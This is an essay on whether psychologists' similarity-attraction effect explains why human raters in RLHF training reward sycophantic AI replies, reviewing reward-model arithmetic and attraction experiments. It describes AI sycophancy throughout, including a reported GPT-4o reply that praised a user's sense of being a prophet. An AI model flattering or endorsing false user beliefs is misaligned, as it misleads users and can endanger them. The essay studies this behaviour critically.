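# Does attraction to similar opinions explain why human raters reward sycophantic AI replies?

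## How human ratings train an assistant, and what the explanation claims

In research on AI assistants, sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a weak business plan because the user sounds proud of it, or drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects. One proposed explanation concerns the people who rate an assistant's replies during training. Psychologists find that the more attitudes people share with someone, the more they like that person, which is called the similarity-attraction effect. People also tend to trust those who share their opinions and to think them competent. If raters react to an assistant's replies in the same way, they will favour replies that match their opinions, and training on their choices will produce an assistant that agrees with people.

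Broader concerns about human approval came before the similarity-attraction explanation. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" (quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). Ethan Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 about language models that repeat users' preferred answers back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether flaws in human preferences were to blame. None of this work depended on attraction to similar opinions, which is one of many ways human approval can go wrong.

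### From one choice to a trained assistant

Suppose a user writes that lightning hit the oak in his field last summer and never strikes the same place twice, so he plans to shelter under the tree in the next storm. He asks how far from the trunk to stand. One reply recommends two metres. Another explains that lightning can strike the same place many times, that standing under a lone tree in a storm is dangerous, and that he should get indoors or into a car. A rater picks the better reply, and that pick is called a preference comparison. The two replies form a mixed pair because one endorses the user's view and the other corrects it.

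Developers collect such picks because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a reply good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure of that name (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model, which until then could only continue a text, to answer questions. They then gather preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model (called a preference model in some papers), which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

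*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four replies contains six pairwise choices and a ranking of nine contains 36.

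The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Equal scores give 50%. Say that the reward model, partway through its training, gives 1.5 to the reply that corrects the man with the oak and 0.7 to the reply that goes along with him. The difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) comes to about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the correction is 69%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.7 would give the same prediction, since only the gap counts.

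Now the rater picks the agreeing reply. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, here −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. If the rater had picked the correcting reply, the penalty would have been 0.37. To reduce the penalty, training raises the agreeing reply's score and lowers the correcting reply's score. It pushes the gap between them a little more than twice as hard as the expected choice would have pushed it the other way. With enough comparisons, the scores come to match the split among raters. If 60 raters in 100 chose the agreeing reply, the best-fitting gap would be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of agreement.

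This arithmetic leaves out the rater's reasons for a choice. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score stands for whatever aspects of a reply the rater was using, and it is an extrapolation outside the range of the labelled data. Reward models must extrapolate often, because hardly any prompt comes up twice. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on about 33,000 prompts, a tiny sample of what people might type. On a new prompt, the reward model can only go by features that accompanied winning replies elsewhere, such as a clear layout, a confident tone or, possibly, agreement with what the user has just said.

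Developers now combine RLHF with training on problems that have checkable answers, and language models supply many of the preference judgements that people used to give. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from an AI model less than a cent, though he adds that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. An explanation based on raters' psychology applies directly only to the part of training that uses human choices.

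### Which agreement counts

Agreeing with a user is often right. If the man had written that a lone oak is a bad place to wait out a storm, a good assistant would have agreed, and a good rater would have preferred that reply.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formalizes this distinction. A(x, y) measures how strongly a reply y endorses the stance that a prompt x conveys, on a scale from 0 to 1, and deliberately excludes whether the stance is true. Sycophancy is the average of A over prompts whose stance is false. A prompt can convey a stance without stating it outright, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change.

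This works well for lightning and less well for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Lambert recounts a case from April 2025 in which a user told OpenAI's newly updated GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". No reference work could settle what the reply should have been, but few people would defend the one it gave. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Their definition covers this case, but readers must largely decide for themselves what counts as "unwanted".

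*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. The reply shifts towards that cue. The shift makes the reply less accurate, less critical of the user's premises or less open about uncertainty, or it leaves out a needed correction. Changing an answer in light of new evidence doesn't meet the third condition, and warmth meets it only if it displaces a correction. The two-metre reply about the oak meets all three conditions even though it never states that lightning avoids old targets, because it accepts that premise and builds on it. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement and count it among the subtler forms of sycophancy.

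An assistant can give a wrong answer that matches the user's without being sycophantic. If it repeats the lightning myth to everybody, it is ignorant, and the user has not influenced its answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) excludes such cases by examining only questions that a model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. It also separates agreement from praise directed at the user. This distinction matters because similarity-attraction should be better at explaining why raters reward agreement with their opinions and claims. Praise for a user's poem has a simpler explanation, which is that people like to have their work praised.

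The definition of sycophancy is still unsettled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds no clear line between sycophancy and personalization, the adjustment of replies to a particular user's tastes, and notes that one pair of researchers renamed their subject "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models can have the same sycophancy score for different reasons, and that a remedy that works on one may do nothing for the other. A theory about raters could therefore explain only some kinds of sycophancy.

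### Whose opinion the reply matches

The man with the oak may or may not be the person who rates the replies, and much of the argument depends on whether he is.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used author-coupled labelling, in which the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies. Crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic wrote a message on any topic they liked, chose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies, and continued the conversation from there. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used independent labelling, in which someone else judges the replies. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and the contractors who ranked the replies had to infer what those customers had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could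 differ from what its author had meant.

Under author-coupled labelling, the rater's view matches the user's stated view if the rater writes sincerely, though a paid worker who needs a topic may well invent a user with a problem and opinions. Under independent labelling, the two views can differ, which makes it possible to distinguish two tendencies that look identical when the views match. Self-agreement is a rater's tendency to favour the reply that matches the rater's own belief. Siding with the user is a tendency to favour the reply that supports what the user said, whether or not the rater agrees. If a rater who also believes the myth judges replies to the oak prompt, both tendencies favour the two-metre reply. If the rater is a meteorologist, self-agreement favours the correction, while siding with the user still favours the two-metre reply. Self-agreement cannot influence a rater who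 has no opinion about lightning.

Similarity-attraction concerns the rater's opinions, while sycophancy concerns the user's, so the explanation needs a link between the two. The most direct link is author-coupled labelling, in which users rate the replies to their own messages. If one user writes that lightning never strikes twice, another writes that it often does, and each prefers replies that share their view, the first rewards the myth and the second rewards the truth. No fixed opinion about lightning fits both choices, but the rule "agree with the prompt" does, and a reward model could apply that rule to tax law or medicine as well. Shapira and colleagues also stress that the bias that produces sycophancy depends on the prompt, so it can appear on both sides of a dispute.

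If outside raters judge the replies to both messages instead, and most of them believe the myth, a preference for replies that match their own opinions will favor the myth on both prompts. The second user then gets a reply that contradicts a correct statement. An assistant trained on these ratings would learn the raters' opinions. It would be biased, quite possibly in a harmful way, without being sycophantic.

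Real data would be less clean than this, because users and raters share many popular errors. People who believe that lightning never strikes twice probably mention it more often than people who know better, so an outside rater who shares the myth will often be agreeing with the user as well. Independent labelling should therefore weaken the link between self-agreement and sycophancy but not remove it, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled data, in which the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies, yield more sycophantic assistants. Lambert traces the question of whether to split the jobs of writing and rating to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. He points out that splitting them makes long conversations impractical to collect, because the person typing has to wait for somebody else to choose each reply.

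### Four links and five rivals

Put together, the explanation is a chain:

1. The reply matches the rater's own view.
2. The match makes the rater like or trust the source of the reply more.
3. The liking or trust raises the rating of the reply itself.
4. The reward model learns agreement with the user as a general feature of good replies.

The second link requires raters to react to each text as if it had its own speaker. In the psychology of attraction, people respond to a person with a set of attitudes, someone they might want to meet. A rater compares two unsigned texts, and in the set-up of Bai and colleagues both could come from the same model. If the rater thinks of them as two drafts by one assistant, there is only one speaker to like, so similarity-attraction can't favour either draft. How strong the effect is between a rater and a text is therefore a separate question from how strong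 it is between people.

The third link is a halo effect, in which a favourable judgement on one trait raises judgements on unrelated ones. Here, liking the source would have to raise raters' judgements of how helpful or accurate its reply is. Instructions to raters only weakly discourage this. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that come from raters themselves and often fall outside any criteria a developer would think to write down. The preference for an agreeable reply must also be strong enough to affect the training data. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, discarded every comparison at the weakest setting, and weighted the rest equally. A faint preference for the agreeable reply would therefore be excluded, but one just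 above the weakest setting would count as much as a strong one.

The fourth link can fail even when the first three hold. It fails with the outside raters who all believe the myth. They prefer replies that share their view, but their ratings give the reward model no information about users.

A rater can also choose the two-metre reply for reasons that don't involve attraction, and the dataset will contain the same entry. One is biased assimilation, the habit of judging evidence or arguments to be sounder when they support what one already believes. This would make the reply look better reasoned to a rater who shares the myth, without changing how the rater feels about its source. A rater who knows that lightning can strike twice may still side with the user, thinking that an assistant ought to back the person it is helping. Some raters may enjoy being flattered, mainly those who wrote the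 prompt themselves and like hearing that their plan is clever. Or the rater may not notice the error, and choose the reply that is shorter or friendlier.

The last rival explanation is that replies that agree with the user are often correct. It doesn't require raters to make a mistake, on the oak prompt or any other. If users are right more often than they are wrong, accurate raters will mostly choose replies that agree with the user, and a reward model that cannot check the facts may learn to score agreement as a sign of accuracy.

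## Experiments on shared attitudes and liking

The link from agreement to liking is the best-tested step in this chain. Ah Yun traces the observation that friends tend to think alike back to Aristotle in *The Effect of Attitude Similarity On Interpersonal Attraction*, a dissertation that pools 80 studies. In the 1930s, researchers measured this similarity in married couples and friends. Such correlations can't show that agreement causes liking, since people who like each other may also come to think alike. In 1961, the psychologist Donn Byrne published the first of a long series of experiments, run at the University of Texas, in which the experimenter decided how much two people agreed.

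### The bogus stranger

Byrne's experiments on shared attitudes and liking involved two people, one of whom he invented. *Validating Cognitive and Emotional Urges in Comprehending One's Surroundings* (Singh, 2023) describes the procedure. Students first fill in a survey of their attitudes on issues that divide them, such as premarital sex. For each issue, they tick one of six statements ranging from "very much against" to "very much in favor", with no neutral option.

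Typically about a week later, the experimenter fills in a new copy of the survey, working from the participant's own answers, and tells the participant that an unknown student of the same sex completed it. To fake an agreement, the experimenter ticks a statement one step from the participant's, on the same side of the issue. To fake a disagreement, the experimenter moves three steps, which always lands on the opposite side. A participant who was mildly in favour of premarital sex therefore reads that the stranger is either in favour or very much against. The experimenter can set the share of agreements anywhere from none to all.

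The student then rates the stranger on Byrne's Interpersonal Judgment Scale. Four of its six items cover the stranger's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. The other two cover how much the student would like the stranger and would like to work with them, and only these two count towards the attraction score. Both are rated from 1 to 7, so the score ranges from 2 to 14, with a midpoint of 8. The two students never meet, so looks, voice and manners cannot affect the ratings.

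In 1965 Byrne and his colleague Nelson pooled the results of 790 people who had read such surveys and fitted a straight line to them. Byrne and Clore (1966), in *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, quote it as

Y = 5.44X + 6.62

where X is the proportion of matching answers and Y is attraction. Ah Yun gives the same coefficients. A stranger who agrees with the participant on three issues out of twelve gets 5.44 × 0.25 + 6.62, or 7.98, which is almost exactly the midpoint. One who agrees on nine out of twelve gets 10.70. Each extra agreement in twelve is worth a little under half a point.

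Byrne and Clore tested whether the result depended on the paper survey. They randomly assigned 120 students to watch a colour film of the stranger giving opinions, listen to a tape of the same words, or read a duplicated sheet of answers. Liking rose with agreement, and the medium made no significant difference, though with about 40 students per medium the experiment could have missed a modest one. The new line, Y = 6.74X + 5.06, was steeper than the old one and puts the same two strangers at about 6.7 and 10.1. Byrne and Clore thought this might be because participants judged the stranger soon after filling in their own survey, so the slope depends on the set-up. The experiment is relevant to written replies because agreement increased liking even when participants only read a sheet of ticked answers.

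Byrne and Nelson's line relates liking to the proportion of agreement, regardless of the number of issues. Ah Yun found that the percentage of agreement helped explain why results varied between studies, but the number of issues did not. A reply to the man with the oak agrees or disagrees with one belief, so its proportion of agreement is either 1 or 0. The line gives liking scores of 12.06 and 6.62 for those values. This large gap is unreliable for a single belief, because Byrne's strangers typically gave opinions on a whole list of issues.

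*Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* (Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the case of a single opinion. In four studies, 428 students gave their views on a tax on junk food or on compulsory drug tests for welfare recipients, then read about someone with a strong position on that issue. The closer the students' views were to this person's, the more they liked the person, with a correlation of .46. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from .25 to .67), and the studies differed a good deal from one another. Everyone in a given study read the same position, so the students' existing opinions determined who agreed with it. A tendency for supporters of a junk-food tax to be kinder to strangers would poorly explain the whole pattern, because the person they read about opposed the tax in two of the studies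 and supported it in another.

The effect was about twice as strong for students who held their opinion firmly (a correlation of .44) as for those who held it loosely (.22). Most people don't have strong opinions about lightning, so a rater who vaguely believes it never strikes twice should feel less drawn to a reply that shares this belief than a rater with strong views on welfare would to a reply that shares those views.

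### How strong the effect is and when it fades

The broadest estimate comes from *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008), which combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies of similarity in attitudes and personality. Attraction correlated at .47 with actual similarity, which researchers calculate by comparing two people's answers, and at .39 with perceived similarity, which is how alike one person believes the two of them are.

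A correlation of .47 is large by the standards of social psychology. Suppose half the participants in an experiment meet a stranger who agrees with them and half meet one who disagrees, and that their ratings follow a bell curve. In a random pair with one participant from each half, the one who met the agreeing stranger will have given the higher rating about 77% of the time.

Contact between two people weakens the effect of actual similarity. Montoya and colleagues found the effect strongest when people had not interacted. Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013), in *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context*, report from the same meta-analysis that the correlation was .21 in studies where people had spent up to a few hours together. In existing relationships it was .08, too small to distinguish from zero. By the same conversion, these correlations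 come to about 62 and 55 times in 100. The correlation for perceived similarity did not vary with the amount of contact.

Ah Yun found that attitude similarity had no effect on liking after conversations of about five minutes, but an effect reappeared in conversations of up to half an hour. This may be because people who have just met talk about safe subjects and don't find out whether they agree. That explanation fits an older study by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who followed groups of housemates and reported in 1961 that shared attitudes predicted who liked whom only after the housemates had had time to learn each other's views.

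Tidwell and colleagues tested actual and perceived similarity side by side at speed-dating events. About eleven days beforehand, 187 students filled in a questionnaire on topics such as personality, politics, religion and interests. Each student then had four-minute dates with eleven or twelve others and rated each partner straight afterwards. The researchers calculated actual similarity on 26 measures. Its average standardized effect on romantic liking was .005, which is close to zero. The effect of similar politics was .04, just short of statistical significance. A second analysis separated the match between two people from how popular one was and how easily pleased the other was. The average effect in that analysis was .020, which was statistically significant but negligible.

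Perceived similarity predicted liking better, but the size of the effect depended on how similarity was measured. Tidwell and colleagues found an average effect of .050 when they compared students' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the partner, trait by trait, and an effect of .75 when they asked whether the two "seemed to have a lot in common".

Liking itself probably accounts for much of that last number. Students answered both sets of questions within a couple of minutes of each other, and the measure of liking included an item about having "a real connection", which is hard to tell apart from having a lot in common. People also infer similarity from liking. Moss, Byrne and colleagues (1975), in *Informational Versus Affective Determinants of Interpersonal Attraction*, reversed the usual experiment by telling participants how attractive a stranger was and asking them to fill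 in the stranger's attitudes. Participants gave more attractive strangers attitudes closer to their own. So when a rater says that a reply they like "thinks like me", they may see the similarity because they like the reply.

The speed-dating results are weaker evidence against the explanation of sycophancy than they may seem, because people on a four-minute date may never learn each other's opinions. The replies in a mixed pair usually state the opinions, and the rater has to read them. Actual and perceived agreement should therefore be closer for raters than for speed daters, which makes Byrne's experiments the better guide. However, a rater could miss both the agreement and the error in a reply that accepts a premise without stating it, like the one that recommends two metres from the trunk.

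The headline correlation also calls for caution because, as Tidwell and colleagues point out, only two of the 313 studies dated from 2000 or later, so most of the evidence predates modern standards for sample sizes and statistics. Newer work, including the four studies by Philipp-Muller and colleagues, has not overturned the correlation. *Similarity-attraction proves to be a surprisingly unshakable psychological effect* (Dolan, 2024) also describes research in which members of ethnic, religious and political groups preferred closer contact with people they saw as similar to themselves.

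### Why agreement might attract

Psychologists have disagreed about why shared attitudes increase liking for as long as they have studied the effect. The disagreement matters here because some of the proposed causes could easily affect a rater who is reading a text, while others require the rater to be dealing with a person.

Byrne thought agreement works as a reward because people want to understand the world and be right about it, and on many subjects they can check their views only against other people's. Agreement reassures them, which feels good, and they come to associate that feeling with the person who agreed. Byrne and Nelson treated similar attitudes as one kind of reward that was convenient to study, and proposed a more general "law of attraction" in which liking for a person rises linearly with the proportion of rewards among everything that person delivers.

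If people like agreement because it reassures them, it should attract them most when they can't look up the answer. Singh reports two tests of this. Byrne, Nelson and Reeves found in 1966 that similarity had a stronger effect on attraction when the views were hard to verify. Singh and his co-workers repeated the comparison in 2017 with participants in Asia, and also asked how far the stranger's views had confirmed the participants' own. Similarity again raised attraction more for attitudes than for checkable facts. The part of the effect that came through this sense of confirmation was .29 for attitudes and .17 for facts.

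Similarity-attraction ought to be relatively weak on matters of fact, such as whether lightning can strike the same oak twice. That complicates using it to explain sycophancy, which is easiest to identify on those questions. The effect should be stronger on politics, morals or how to bring up children, where it is much harder to say that an assistant was wrong to agree. A researcher who tests raters only on trivia could miss most of it.

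A rival account holds that people treat agreement as information about someone's qualities. Most people think their own opinions are sensible, so they judge someone who shares them to be sensible too, and they like people who seem to have good qualities. Warm feelings may follow from this judgement. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared this account with Byrne's using 240 laboratory studies. They examined how the effect varied with the number of attitudes, the proportion that matched, how central the attitudes were to the participant, and how salient the information was. Proportion, centrality and salience all made a difference, and Montoya and Horton judged the pattern largely consistent with the information account.

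This is not decisive, because Byrne's law is about proportions, and his supporters could reply that agreement on something a person cares about is more rewarding. Still, if the information account is roughly right, liking someone and having a good opinion of their abilities are hard to separate, because the good opinion produces the liking. In the attraction explanation of sycophancy, liking influences judgements of quality, whereas on the information account the rater has already judged quality, at least that of the source, before any liking arises.

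The third account is that people like those who agree with them because they expect those people to like them. In 1966 Aronson and Worchel tested this by repeating one of Byrne's experiments with the two people face to face. They varied whether the partner agreed with the participant and whether the partner expressed a good opinion of the participant. Only the partner's opinion of the participant affected how much the participant liked them. This suggested that shared attitudes had increased liking in earlier experiments because participants took them as a sign of being liked.

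In *Similarity versus liking*, Byrne and Griffitt (1966) replied within the year that Aronson and Worchel's agreeing and disagreeing partners covered too narrow a range of similarity for the experiment to have much chance of detecting its effect. When Byrne and Griffitt repeated the study, again face to face but with a wider range, agreement and personal evaluations each affected attraction.

Singh, Goh and colleagues (2015), in *The Similarity and Liking Effects on Interpersonal Attraction*, gave each of 176 students in Southeast Asia a faked attitude survey from a future partner. Some students also read ratings that the partner had supposedly given them after seeing their own survey, which showed either strong liking or strong dislike. Agreement raised attraction by about the same amount whether the partner liked the student, disliked the student or had given no ratings. This suggests that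 attitudes don't matter only as a clue to being liked, because students who had read the ratings no longer needed that clue.

Being liked accounted for more than 25% of the relevant variation in attraction, and similarity for more than 7%. Singh and colleagues note that most earlier experiments also found a larger effect for being liked. But the comparison is fair only if the two manipulations were equally strong. In this experiment the partner's key ratings of the student were either all 1 or all 7, and it is hard to say what amount of agreement would be equally extreme. If Byrne and Griffitt were right, a mismatch of this kind produced Aronson and Worchel's null result.

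An AI reply can both share the man's belief about lightning and tell him what a careful planner he is. The experiments give some reason to expect the compliment to have a larger effect than the agreement, and since the two effects add up, a reply with both should do best. They also show how easily a researcher could mistake one effect for the other. If replies that agree with the user also tend to be more complimentary, raters may be rewarding the compliments rather than the agreement.

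Singh and colleagues also asked students how much they trusted the partner and respected the partner's abilities, with items such as whether the partner would make a good leader. Agreement raised both ratings, which statistically mediated much of its effect on attraction. The researchers favored a model in which agreement increases trust, trust increases respect, and respect increases attraction. This mediation evidence is weaker than the rest because the experimenters manipulated agreement but only measured trust and respect. The trust, respect and attraction ratings also came from one questionnaire and correlated at between .62 and .66. Separate experiments are needed to test whether people also judge someone's work more favorably when that person agrees with them.

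### Attraction or repulsion

All three accounts assume that agreement increases liking. In 1986 the psychologist Milton Rosenbaum argued that it doesn't, and that the effect comes entirely from disagreement reducing liking. He reasoned that people expect others to share their views, so they learn nothing new from agreement, while disagreement is an unpleasant surprise that drives them away. Byrne's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because any rise in the proportion of agreement is an equal fall in the proportion of disagreement.

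To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a third group that learns nothing about the stranger's attitudes. If Rosenbaum was right, this group should like the stranger as much as people who are told the stranger agrees with them. But people in the third group may assume that the stranger agrees with them, in which case the group is not a neutral control. Ah Yun judged that researchers had not run enough adequate tests to confirm Rosenbaum's hypothesis.

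Singh and Simons (2010), in *Attitudes and attraction*, reviewed the evidence that had accumulated since. They accept that disagreement seems to affect attraction more than agreement does, and give two possible reasons. People may be optimistic about strangers, so they already mildly like a supposedly neutral partner and agreement can raise their liking less. Or they may give more weight to dissimilar attitudes, as they often do to bad news. Agreement could still increase attraction under either explanation. Byrne and Nelson's line is compatible with the first, since a stranger who agrees exactly half the time gets 9.34, more than a point above the middle of the scale.

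Preference comparisons can't settle the matter either, because they come out the same whether raters were drawn to the reply that endorsed the myth or put off by the one that corrected it. A third reply that took no position would help distinguish the two, such as one that tells the man to get indoors during a storm without saying whether lightning strikes twice. If raters are mainly avoiding contradiction, this reply should do nearly as well as the agreeing one (provided they don't take the advice itself as a contradiction). If agreement attracts them, it should lose to the agreeing one. Developers could get rid of much of the problem in the first case by teaching assistants to correct people less bluntly, but that would not be enough in the second.

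### A reply with no stranger behind it

In several ways, a rater is closer to Byrne's participants than to someone on a date. Contact is brief, and the rater usually knows nothing about who or what produced the reply and learns its opinions from text. Montoya and colleagues found that actual similarity had its strongest effect in this sort of situation, before any interaction. A rater who holds a long conversation with an assistant may be in a different position, but the studies of existing relationships compare people who have known each other for months or years, so they provide little evidence about a twenty-minute chat.

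The resemblance is weaker when it comes to what else is on the page. Byrne's participants had almost nothing to go on except the stranger's attitudes. A reply about sheltering from a storm also has a length, a tone, a structure and some advice in it. How far these would drown out the agreement depends on how people combine information. On one theory they take a weighted average:

attraction = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

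where each s is how favourable a piece of information is and each w is the weight it gets. Say that agreement is worth 12 and disagreement 6. With nothing else to consider, the gap between an agreeing and a disagreeing source is 6 points. Now add a second piece of information, the same for both sources, worth 9 and with three times the weight. The agreeing source gets (12 + 27) / 4, or 9.75, the disagreeing one gets 8.25, and the gap has shrunk to 1.5. If people simply add up what they know instead of averaging it, the gap stays at 6 however much else they learn.

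The laboratory evidence doesn't show whether people add or average the information. Singh and colleagues found that similarity had the same effect with and without information about the partner's liking, which is what adding would produce. Averaging would also produce this result if students who saw no ratings had assumed that the partner was lukewarm about them. An earlier experiment they discuss, by Insko and co-workers in 1973, suggested that similarity had a stronger effect when attitudes were the only information. In long, detailed replies, the effect could therefore range from almost as large as Byrne's to barely noticeable to raters.

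The largest difference is that Byrne's participants thought the survey came from a fellow student, and in later versions of the experiment they expected to meet that student and work together. Someone rating an unsigned reply has no such expectation. Of the proposed causes, the hope of being liked in return therefore seems the least likely to apply to AI replies, unless raters treat the assistant as someone who can like them. Reassurance might still apply, since it can be pleasant to read one's own view whoever wrote it, although a machine's opinion may count for less than a peer's. The information account requires only that raters wonder whether the source is any good. Experiments with AI systems are needed to show which of these causes carry over.

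Byrne's scale also measures reactions to a person. Participants said whether they would like the stranger and enjoy working with them, and how intelligent and moral the stranger seemed. None of the six items covers the quality of the stranger's answers, which is much closer to what a rater of AI replies has to judge.

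## Experiments on agreement and judgements of competence, work and arguments

Developers ask raters which reply is better, and a person can like a source without thinking much of its answers. Similarity-attraction can therefore affect the ratings only if agreement also improves people's opinion of what the source knows or has produced. Byrne's questionnaire gave an early hint that it does. Schoedel, Frederickson and Knight (1975) report in *An extrapolation of the physical attractiveness and sex variables* that Byrne's participants also rated strangers who shared their attitudes as more intelligent, better informed, more moral and better adjusted.

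The result for morality isn't surprising, because most people think their own moral views are right and an attitude survey contains some evidence about a stranger's morals. It contains much less evidence about whether the stranger is intelligent or follows the news. But participants had to answer every item and had almost nothing else to go on, so their ratings of intelligence and knowledge of the news may have been little more than guesses. Raters of AI replies, by contrast, have a piece of work to look at.

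### The same performance in front of different observers

In *Attitude similarity, interpersonal attraction, and evaluative social perception*, Smith, Meadow and Sisk (1970) had observers judge a stranger's performance on a verbal learning task. They led each observer to believe that the stranger's attitudes were either more similar or less similar to the observer's own. The observer then watched the stranger try to learn the material, supposedly getting an electric shock for each wrong response. The stranger was a confederate of the experimenters and performed identically every time.

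Observers who thought the stranger shared their attitudes liked him more, both before and after watching him. They also rated his performance significantly more favourably, and tended to think the shocks hurt him more. All observers saw the same performance, with shocks marking the errors, so a better performance can't explain the higher ratings. However, similarity and liking rose together, so the experiment can't show whether liking caused the better ratings or agreement improved them directly.

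A more elaborate experiment found no evidence that agreement affects ratings of work. In *The Effect of Perceived Attitude Similarity on Performance Ratings*, a University of Maryland thesis, students learned that a manager agreed or disagreed with them on several issues, or learned nothing about the manager's attitudes. They then watched a video in which the manager handled a difficult subordinate's performance review well, moderately well or badly. Some students also saw bar graphs of performance data that matched the video. Agreement was expected to matter most when the manager did moderately well and there were no graphs, but it made no significant difference in any condition, on either of two rating forms.

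The thesis concludes that the task wasn't ambiguous enough, meaning that students could see for themselves how good the manager was. That explanation came after the results, and the experiment already included a middling manager as the case that was hard to judge. Another possible reason is that agreement had only a small effect on how much students liked the manager, far smaller than the effect of the manager's performance, so there was little extra liking that could have raised their ratings of the work.

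If ambiguity does matter, agreement should influence raters more on subjects where they can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Raters can easily see that a limerick doesn't rhyme, but a claim about tax law takes time to check, and Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

### Shared politics and skill with shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked whether people would think someone was better at classifying coloured shapes because that person shared their politics. Since politics and shape classification are unrelated, this design separated agreement from ability more cleanly.

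The researchers recruited participants online in the United States, showed them one shape at a time and asked whether it was a "blap". The researchers had labelled half the shapes as blaps at random, but participants believed they could learn a rule by trial and error. They were right 48% of the time on average. After each answer, participants saw another person's answer, and then whether each of them was correct. The researchers mixed political statements in with the shapes, such as the claim that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. Participants said whether they agreed and then saw the other person's response.

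The "other people" were four algorithms, each represented by a photograph of an animal so that race and gender could not affect the results. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one algorithm classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing. Participants saw each algorithm answer 20 political questions and classify 20 shapes. On the shapes, each algorithm gave the same answer as the participant about half the time.

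Participants then rated how competent each source was at spotting blaps. In the final stage they classified 120 new shapes without feedback. For each shape, they answered, chose which of two sources to hear from, saw that source's answer and could then change their own. The researchers had promised a bonus for good performance, so participants had a financial reason to pick the more accurate source. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice with small changes, and the table shows both sets of results.

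| Source | Rated competence at shapes (0 to 100), first / second run | Share of choices, first / second run | Participants' answers changed after the source disagreed, first / second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares politics, accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Shares politics, guessing | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Opposes politics, accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
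| Opposes politics, guessing | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Accuracy raised a source's competence rating, but shared politics raised it more. In the first run, sharing a participant's politics raised the rating by an average of 12.5 points, while being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised it by 6.5. In the second run, the increases were 9.5 and 4.5 points. In both runs, participants rated a politically like-minded source who was right half the time as significantly better at the shape task than a source with opposing politics who was right 80% of the time.

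Their choices followed the same pattern, though less consistently. With no preference, they would have consulted each source 25% of the time. In the first run they chose the like-minded guesser significantly more often than the accurate opponent (30% against 24%), which reduced their accuracy. In the second run the difference (27% against 23%) was not significant. Both runs supported the more general finding that people prefer to consult those who share their politics.

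Marks and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of people's preference for consulting like-minded sources came from thinking them better at shapes. Holding rated competence constant reduced the effect of shared politics on choices from 6.10 to 3.66 in the first run and from 4.73 to 2.70 in the second. By that estimate, perceived competence accounted for a little over 40% of the effect. It accounted for essentially all of the effect on willingness to change an answer, since the remaining effects of 0.23 in one run and −0.11 in the other were not distinguishable from zero.

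They also tested the reverse explanation, that a source's skill at shapes makes it seem more similar and therefore more worth consulting. Participants rated the accurate like-minded source as slightly more similar to themselves than the like-minded one that guessed (81 against 77 in the first run), but this difference did not explain their choices.

This is good evidence that agreement in one area raises judgements of competence in another, even when people have seen how well the source performs and can earn money by judging it correctly. It is weaker evidence about liking, which the researchers didn't measure. They suggest two explanations. One is a halo effect, in which warm feelings towards a political ally improve judgements of the ally's other qualities. The other is a rule of thumb that like-minded people are worth consulting, which participants applied where it made no sense. Only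 the halo effect involves attraction, which the explanation of sycophancy requires. The mediation analysis can't show which explanation is right because, like the one by Singh and colleagues on trust and respect, it relies on ratings that the experimenters measured but did not manipulate.

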